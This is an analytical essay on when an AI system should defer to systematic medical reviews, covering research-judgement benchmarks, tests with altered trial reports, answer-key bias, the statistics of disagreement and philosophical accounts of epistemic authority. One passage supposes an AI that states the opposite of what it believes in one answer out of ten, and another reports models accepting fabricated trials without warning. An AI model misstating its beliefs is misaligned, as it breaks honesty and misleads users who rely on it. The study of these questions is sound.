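Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored proposals that a model had written. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident in both scores and rated one proposal at least two points higher out of five. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 picked the same proposal 60% of the time, and the other models were close to the 50% they would get by guessing. Each model's score has a margin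 of error of about ten percentage points because there are so few pairs.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that scored near chance at predicting these researchers' preferences, although both were among the best on general tests of working through long tasks independently.

Some of the models' mistakes had nothing to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

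The researchers' preferences are also an unreliable standard. Before discussion, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion.

Judging a proposal and judging a trial both require noticing when a design can't support the intended conclusion. But a proposal has no results yet, and its value depends partly on which problems will matter later. Reviewers also have detailed, published criteria for bias in trials. TASTE is therefore some evidence of how models handle disputed judgements, but little evidence of whether they can tell that a migraine trial lost too many patients.

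Results look very different when experiments decide who was right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts designed a series of experiments to solve a fixed problem in AI research, and were scored on how well their solutions worked. The best model, Opus 5.5, could match the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power for experiments. This shows that a model can beat experts at one kind of research judgement while related models do badly at predicting what experts prefer. It doesn't prove that the researchers behind TASTE had poor taste, because designing experiments is a different skill from comparing proposals.

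### When a document contradicts what the model remembers

An AI may remember that reviewers found no clear effect and then read a trial that found a large one. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this conflict in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. In 203 MedEvidence questions and their trial reports, they replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an object such as a SIM card, or a dangerous substance such as heroin.

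Without the reports, the nine models answered "uncertain" more often when the treatment was fake. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, as if the fake treatment were real. One model reasoned that "SIM card", one of the fake treatments, might refer to some flat, possibly absorbable material. Telling the models to be sceptical helped only a little, and the fake treatments still raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

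The models may have been judging only what these reports would show if they were genuine. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually stick to the documents they receive. But the models rarely warned that anything was wrong, and a user would want that warning.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful. If the habit persists, though, an AI's agreement with a review is weak evidence that it recognises the reviewers' authority, since it might accept a badly run trial just as readily. A user who pastes in a single favourable trial of the migraine supplement could lead it to abandon a well-founded verdict. As a precaution, the AI could write down its answer and credence before opening the document, then explain any change.

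Memorization can also distort test results. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* found that GPT-4o-mini was right about 50% of the time on reviews cited fewer than ten times, and almost 80% of the time on reviews cited more than 100 times. Its training data probably included the conclusions of the heavily cited reviews, in which case a high score on them shows recall rather than skill at weighing evidence.

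### When the review is the answer key

MedEvidence and most of the later tests treat the reviewers' conclusion as the correct answer, so a model is marked wrong if it avoids a mistake the reviewers made.

Suppose reviewers answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions and got 950 right. The table compares four AIs' true accuracy with the scores they would get if the reviews were the answer key.

| The AI | Answers that are right | Answers that match the reviews |
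|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1,000 | 950 |
| Makes 30 mistakes, independently of the reviewers | 970 | 923 |
| Copies the reviews | 950 | 1,000 |
| Makes all 50 of the reviewers' mistakes and 20 more | 930 | 980 |

The last AI is the least accurate of the four, yet it scores higher than the one that makes no mistakes.

Mistakes in the reviews can't explain most of the models' errors on MedEvidence. If the reviews were wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that matched them 62% of the time could have been right at most 67% of the time. Such mistakes will matter far more for models that match reviewers 95% of the time.

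Some of MedEvidence's labels are debatable even if the reviewers made no mistakes. When reviewers reported "no significant difference", the people preparing the questions recorded the answer as "no difference". Cochrane warns its own authors that such a result may only mean that the trials were too small to tell. One question asked whether drains prevent lymphocysts, pockets of fluid that can form after surgeons remove lymph nodes. DeepSeek answered "uncertain", citing a conflict between the two studies, but the label was "no difference". DeepSeek hadn't tried to pool the studies, so its answer deserves little credit, but a careful reader might have given the same one. All 24 models were marked wrong on this question and 52 others.

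Nobody knows how often reviewers are wrong. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) points out that researchers still need to find out how many eligible studies standard two-person screening misses.

### Tests that can show the reviewers are wrong

Independent experts could settle the disagreements without knowing which conclusion came from the AI. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) used a similar method to compare four AI systems, removing the systems' names and shuffling the outputs before anyone assessed them. Researchers could also mix in the reviewers' own conclusions, after rewriting everything in the same format so that the style doesn't reveal who wrote what.

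The experts also need to be free to reject the review. Gumus plans to have physicians grade 52 answers without knowing which model wrote them. But the grading criteria will be based on the reviews, so an answer that rightly disagreed with a review would lose points.

Judges who trained the way the reviewers did may make the same mistakes, which a later trial can expose. Before a large trial reports, the AI and the reviewers could each state the probability that the treatment works. Suppose the reviewers say 0.2 and the AI says 0.7. If the trial shows that the treatment works, their Brier penalties are 0.64 and 0.09. If it shows that the treatment doesn't work, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.49. Comparing penalties across a few hundred trials could show who judges better, though a single trial proves little.

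This method is slow, and it covers only questions that someone thought worth a large trial, mostly uncertain ones. Using trials that have already reported would be faster, but a model's training data may include their results. *LLM4SCREENLIT* recommends prospective tests that guard against such leaks.

A quicker test would use reviews that their authors later revised. Researchers could give an AI only the studies in the old version and check whether its objections anticipated changes in the new version's conclusions. Gumus could compare the old and new conclusions for 29 questions, and 11 conclusions had changed.

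Anyone using a revised review to judge whether an AI was right to disagree with the original would need to know why the reviewers changed their minds. If they were responding to a new trial, the old conclusion may have been the right one to draw at the time. If they corrected a mistake in their reasoning, an AI that had spotted it deserves credit. The revised version can be wrong too, especially if the same team wrote both.

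### Who is right in a disagreement

Suppose such tests show that reviewers are right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, the reviewers alone are right on 95 (950 × 0.10), and the AI alone is right on 45 (900 × 0.05). They disagree on those 140 questions, and the reviewers are right on 68% of them.

If the AI improves to 97%, only the AI is right on 48.5 questions and only the reviewers are right on 28.5. The AI is now right in 63% of disagreements. In general, if a is the AI's accuracy and r is the reviewers':

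odds that the AI is right when they disagree = [a / (1 − a)] ÷ [r / (1 − r)]

An AI that is right 97% of the time is therefore wrong in more than a third of its disagreements with these reviewers. Both are usually right, and a disagreement means that one of them has made a rare mistake. (With more than two possible answers, as in MedEvidence, both could be wrong.)

The formula assumes that the mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for an AI that learned from published reviews. In every row of the next table, the reviewers make 50 mistakes in 1,000 questions.

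| The AI's mistakes | Mistakes that both make | Disagreements | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 (independent) | 140 | 32% |
| 100 | 40 | 70 | 14% |
| 30 | 1.5 (independent) | 77 | 63% |
| 30 | 25 | 30 | 83% |

When the AI and the reviewers are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer. So the more of their mistakes they share, the less often they disagree, and the more often the better judge is right when they do. Shared mistakes also make agreement less reassuring. Of the answers on which they agree, 0.6% are wrong in the first row and 4.3% in the second.

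Asking several models doesn't necessarily help. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how models and experts assessed papers on how microbes may cause cancer. Most of the models' ratings of the strength of the evidence were within one level of the experts' consensus. But the models tended to point out the same limitations as each other, while the experts mostly named different ones, so a second expert would be more likely than a second model to notice a new limitation.

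An AI's accuracy can also vary a lot between fields. Suppose the AI that is right 97% of the time makes 4 mistakes on 800 questions about drugs but 26 on 200 questions about surgery, while the reviewers are right 95% of the time on both. If their mistakes are independent within each field, the AI is right in 91% of disagreements about drugs and 26% of those about surgery, both far from the overall figure of 63%.

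Differences this large are plausible. In MedEvidence, models averaged 63% accuracy in oncology and haematology, 34% in surgery and 28% in psychology and neurology, the category closest to migraine. These averages include weak models that often failed to answer in the required format, so they are a better guide to the spread between fields than to what a good model can do.

The reviewers' accuracy varies too. Suppose they are right on 99% of the verdicts they call high-certainty and 85% of those they call low-certainty, while an AI is right on 97% of both. Again assuming independent mistakes, the AI would be right in 25% of disagreements about high-certainty verdicts and 85% of disagreements about low-certainty ones.

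In a dispute over one migraine review, the AI would ideally use its record in similar disputes, but records that specific are short. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an AI that is right in 63% of disagreements from one that is right in half, researchers need about 115 disagreements, which would take about 1,500 questions in the example above. If the AI had been right in eight of ten earlier disputes about low-certainty neurology reviews, the 95% interval for its true accuracy in such disputes would run from 44% to 97%.

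The AI can combine its short record in disputes like this one, 8 right out of 10, with its longer record in all disputes with reviewers. If it has been right in 63% of all its disputes, and it treats that record as worth 20 more disputes like this one, it should estimate its chance of being right as (8 + 12.6)/30, or about 69%.

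## Whether a system that knows more than the reviewers should still defer

Suppose tests on new trials show that an AI correctly answers 99% of yes-or-no questions about migraine drugs and that reviewers correctly answer 95%. On Jäger's definition, an authority must be substantially better placed than whoever defers to it. These reviewers are therefore no longer an authority for this AI on this subject, though they still are for nearly every user who asks about it.

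The reviewers' verdict is still evidence, even for an AI that knows more than they do. Suppose the AI is right on 99% of yes-or-no questions, the reviewers are right on 95%, and the two make mistakes independently. The AI should then be about 99.95% confident in an answer the reviewers share, but only about 84% confident in one they reject.

The AI may also be better than the reviewers at only some tasks, such as pooling results. In that case, it should still defer to them on others, such as rating studies for bias.

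### Deferring to a superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed how to choose the goals of a superintelligent system. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarizes his rule of thumb that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. Bostrom took this as a reason to leave much of the thinking to the system itself.

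This is close to Raz's track-record argument, with a machine as the expert. It would also mean that reviewers should defer to an AI that had clearly surpassed them.

But the principle is about what a superintelligence believes, and people can see only what it says. Suppose a system's beliefs are right 99% of the time, but it states the opposite of what it believes in one answer out of ten. Its statements are then right only 89% of the time, less often than the reviewers are. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses a later definition by Jäger that requires an authority to be both able and prepared to help you reach your goal, so this system would not qualify as one.

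### Can a machine be an authority?

Lange calls an AI that plays the role of a human authority an artificial epistemic authority. Some philosophers think an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which would rule out many AI systems. Rico Hauswald defends a functional account, on which an authority only needs to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange agrees with him and argues that we should reject the accounts that require beliefs, since AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. That inference is hasty, because people may be treating these systems as authorities by mistake.

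*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise however well they predict, so their accuracy doesn't make them authorities. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) replies to Hauswald that a language model can't be an epistemic authority if it can't take responsibility or be held accountable.

If Mizrahi is right, we shouldn't call even a very accurate AI an expert, because nobody can hold it accountable. But its accuracy would still be a reason to believe it. Sailors are right to take notice when a barometer falls, though nobody can hold a barometer accountable either.

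Lange's next question is whether an artificial authority's output should replace the user's own reasons. He thinks the standard objections to preemption get stronger when the authority is an AI:

- An authority may not have considered everything the user knows, and people are more likely to assume that it has when its record is excellent.
- People can get stuck trusting a bad authority. A human expert's mistakes often show as hesitation or contradiction, but an AI may give no such signs, and it may also select what its users read.
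- Users who drop their own reasons may get none in return. A doctor who accepts an AI's reading of a scan may have no idea which features it relied on.

The last objection applies more to image classifiers than to chatbots, which can explain their answers at length, though the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer. The first objection applies fully to chatbots. For example, a user who hasn't mentioned that she is pregnant may assume that the answer about the supplement takes her pregnancy into account.

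Lange concludes that an AI's output should be one weighty reason among the user's others. But under his rule the user defers by default and holds back only under certain conditions, which looks much more like Grundmann's version of preemption than Dougherty's averaging. In *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, Lange (2026) moves further from preemption by weighting an AI's output in proportion to its demonstrated reliability. He leaves open whether people can keep to this weighting, since users tend to treat a chatbot more like a person the longer they talk to it.

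He also thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, regular checks and some way for users to notice when they shouldn't defer. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

### Lange's conditions in reverse

Lange's user holds back from deferring to an AI, or reconsiders, in any of four situations:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the AI.
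- **Signs of unreliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

An AI has reason not to defer to a review when the user's question falls outside what the review studied, just as a person has reason not to defer to an authority on questions outside its domain. If every trial in a review of a supplement lasted twelve weeks, the verdict doesn't cover a user who wants to take it for ten years, and the AI can find this out by reading the review.

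Under Christensen's independence requirement, signs that the review team is unreliable still count if they don't depend on the AI's own opinion of the team's verdicts. Later trials that overturn the team's conclusions would qualify.

The condition about conflicting authorities would excuse an AI as reliable as the reviewers from deferring whenever it disagreed with them, because the AI is itself a comparably reliable authority. This problem doesn't come up for Lange, whose user is usually less reliable than the AI. An AI using the rule should count only third parties, such as a second review team, as conflicting authorities, and shouldn't count another copy of itself.

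An AI should stop deferring because of new evidence only when that evidence would change the reviewers' answer. Merely having new evidence is too low a threshold, because an AI that has read most of the literature will often know something the reviewers plausibly didn't consider. Suppose this happens on 600 questions out of 1,000, but the extra evidence should change the answer on only 15 of them. An AI that stopped deferring on all 600 would gain little from having a rule about when to defer.

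Lange suggests that a user with new reasons can give them to the AI and ask for an updated assessment. An AI can't get an updated review in the middle of a conversation, so it has to use Hall's analyst rule instead and estimate what an updated review would conclude.

### Broken legs

Psychologists have studied how well people decide when to override a usually reliable source. In the 1950s Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If you then learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula, which doesn't cover broken legs because they are so rare.

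Meehl worried that people see broken-leg exceptions too often. In a 1989 article in *Science*, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust described a study of patients who might have a progressive brain disorder. A statistical rule applied to their test results was right 83% of the time, while experienced clinicians with the same results were right 58% of the time. Other experienced clinicians, who also saw the rule's answer and could override it, were right 75% of the time. Their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected, so they would have done better never to override the rule.

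In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones, such as those from a formula. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did worse relative to the mechanical predictions when they had extra information from interviews.

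These results don't transfer directly to an AI facing a review. A review is partly a human judgement, so it lacks some of the consistency that makes formulas hard to beat. An AI may also know of whole trials that the reviewers never saw. But the clinicians with interviews had extra information too, and presumably thought it helped. Dawes and colleagues suggested that clinicians might gain an advantage if they overrode the formulas less often, though nobody had tested this properly.

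Suppose reviewers are right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the AI follows them except on 20, where it gives the opposite answer. If 8 of the 20 overrides are right, the AI gains 8 correct answers and loses 12, so its total falls to 946. It breaks even if 10 are right, and if 15 are right, its total rises to 960.

Getting 15 out of 20 overrides right is hard because only one verdict in 20 is wrong. The AI would have to override 15 of the 50 wrong verdicts (30%) and only 5 of the 950 right ones (0.5%). Whatever prompts it to override must therefore be 57 times as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones. Just to correct as many verdicts as it spoils, the AI would need a sign that is 19 times as common. A retraction notice for the review's largest trial might be that strong a sign, but a general feeling that the reviewers were too strict is very unlikely to be.

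The AI also needs to be right more often if a wrong override does more harm than a right one does good. If it does three times as much, the AI needs to be right in more than 75% of its overrides, because 15 out of 20 would only break even.

A fixed rule against overriding therefore beats case-by-case judgement when the judge overrides badly or when nobody has counted how often the overrides were right. A short list of exceptions can beat both, provided the exceptions are as clear as a broken leg. Even 15 correct overrides out of 20 would be weak evidence that an AI had found such a list, since the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 51% to 91%.

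### When everyone asks the same model

Suppose 1,000 doctors each advise 100 patients about the supplement, and each doctor independently has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. About 10,000 patients will get bad advice, and the number will almost certainly be between 7,000 and 13,000. If all 100,000 patients instead ask one model with the same 10% chance of error, the expected number is still 10,000, but there is a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that everybody does.

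Mistakes that everyone shares are harder to notice. When two doctors disagree, their patient has a reason to ask more questions, but asking the same model twice will probably produce the same answer. However, a developer can correct one model much faster than anyone could retrain 1,000 doctors.

Reviews have the same weakness, since doctors who all follow one review share its mistakes. The size of an AI's audience is therefore a reason to keep several independent judges, even if one of them is the best, but not a reason to prefer the review's verdict to the AI's.

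Reviews can easily lose their independence. Suppose five reports each favour a treatment with a likelihood ratio of 4. Starting from even odds, you should be 99.9% confident that the treatment works if the reports are independent, but only 80% confident if four of them copied the first. The copying can be unintentional. For example, reviewers might use a model to draft their conclusions, and the next model might then learn from their review.

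If an AI always defers, users may mistake its answer for a second opinion when it only repeats the review's verdict. The AI and the reviewers can avoid this problem by recording their conclusions before they see each other's.

Lange adds that specialists who always relay an AI's answers may lose the skill needed to check them. If reviewers stopped reading trials because an AI read them better, soon nobody might be able to spot its mistakes.

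### Claims that users can't check

A user can't easily tell an AI that knows more than the reviewers from one that only sounds as if it does. If one in five AI systems knows more than the reviewers but all of them claim to, the claim has only a 20% chance of being true. Independent test results would be much better evidence, as long as they covered the kind of question the user is asking.

Users can usually see who wrote a review, what interests they declared and what methods they used, and a journal can retract the review. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains that philosophers of science largely agree that scientists must trust one another, not merely rely on one another, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. She argues that this view makes it hard to account for science that depends on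 opaque AI.

Accountability matters partly because it gets mistakes corrected, and that benefit should show up in the reviewers' track record. But it also matters for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If a patient stops taking a prescribed drug because of bad advice, someone should explain what went wrong and put it right. The company behind the AI can do this only if the AI recorded why it departed from the review.

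### The cost of repeating a known error

Deferring can also do serious harm. For decades, experts advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues concluded in 2005 that evidence available by 1970 already showed this was probably dangerous, and that a systematic review then might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the UK. This is a strong argument for reviews, since the experts giving the advice hadn't done one. But an AI that had read the early studies and still repeated the official advice would have helped that advice persist.

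The same thing can happen on a smaller scale when a review contains a mistake. Suppose 1,000 people a week ask an AI about the migraine supplement, and the AI has confirmed that the reviewers' verdict depends on a mistake. If the review isn't updated for two years, an AI that always defers will give about 104,000 people an answer based on that mistake. The AI should tell the reviewers, but that won't help the people who ask before the update.

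### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). One of the Spec's five main values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

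An AI that follows these values can't hide a review or a well-founded doubt about it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that also warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" for people's. That passage is about what users want, though, and doesn't tell a model to accept experts' factual claims.

The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was more detailed about factual questions. It asked models to use reliable sources, emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support and, when there were several perspectives, give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidential support usually match, but they differ when an AI finds a serious mistake in a widely accepted review, and the phrase doesn't specify which should count for more.

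That version of the Spec also treated deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying. An AI that had confirmed that the reviewers made a mistake, then repeated their verdict without mentioning it, would have broken this rule. Mowshowitz, who went through the changes, considers the new Spec similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

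OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters when a user begins with "since the review proved that it doesn't work" but the review found too little evidence to tell.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override. A hospital could therefore tell its system to report only official verdicts. OpenAI also describes the Spec as a target that its models don't yet fully meet.

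### Three policies compared

An AI that disagrees with a review could follow one of three policies. It could always defer. It could defer except under certain conditions, such as when the review contains a confirmed mistake or a sound new trial would change the answer. Or it could give its own conclusion alongside the review's and explain why it disagrees.

The table shows how many of 1,000 yes-or-no questions users would get right if reviewers were right on 950 and the AI's mistakes were independent of theirs. Under the second policy, the AI overrides 20 verdicts and is right on 8, 15 or 19 of them, depending on its reliability. The last two columns both cover the third policy, because its results depend on whom users believe.

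| The AI's accuracy | Always defer | Defer unless conditions are met | Own conclusion, and users always accept it | Own conclusion, but users side with the review in half of the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 950 | 946 | 800 | 875 |
| 95% | 950 | 960 | 950 | 950 |
| 99% | 950 | 968 | 990 | 970 |

An AI that is right 80% of the time should simply defer. The second policy does only slightly worse, because it allows so few overrides. The third does much worse, and showing users the review's verdict undoes only part of the harm.

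If the AI and the reviewers are equally accurate, the AI gains nothing by always preferring its own conclusions, since it is right in exactly half of their disagreements. The second policy does better because the AI prefers its own conclusions only in the disagreements where it is most likely to be right.

At 99%, the third policy is best, though users who can't tell how good the AI is will lose much of the benefit. It also avoids some problems that the totals leave out. Users see both verdicts and can compare the reasons, and the AI's answer stays separate from the reviewers'. An AI that defers can keep some of these advantages by mentioning any serious doubt about the reviewers' verdict, even when the doubt isn't strong enough to override it.

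The choice is harder when nobody is sure how accurate the AI is. Suppose a developer thinks its system is equally likely to be right on 80% or 99% of migraine questions. The expected number of correct answers is then 957 under the second policy, 950 under always deferring, and 895 under the third policy if users accept whatever the AI concludes. The developer would need to be about 87% sure of the higher figure for the third policy to be the better choice. Since an AI can be excellent on drugs and poor on surgery, the developer would have to establish its accuracy separately for each field.
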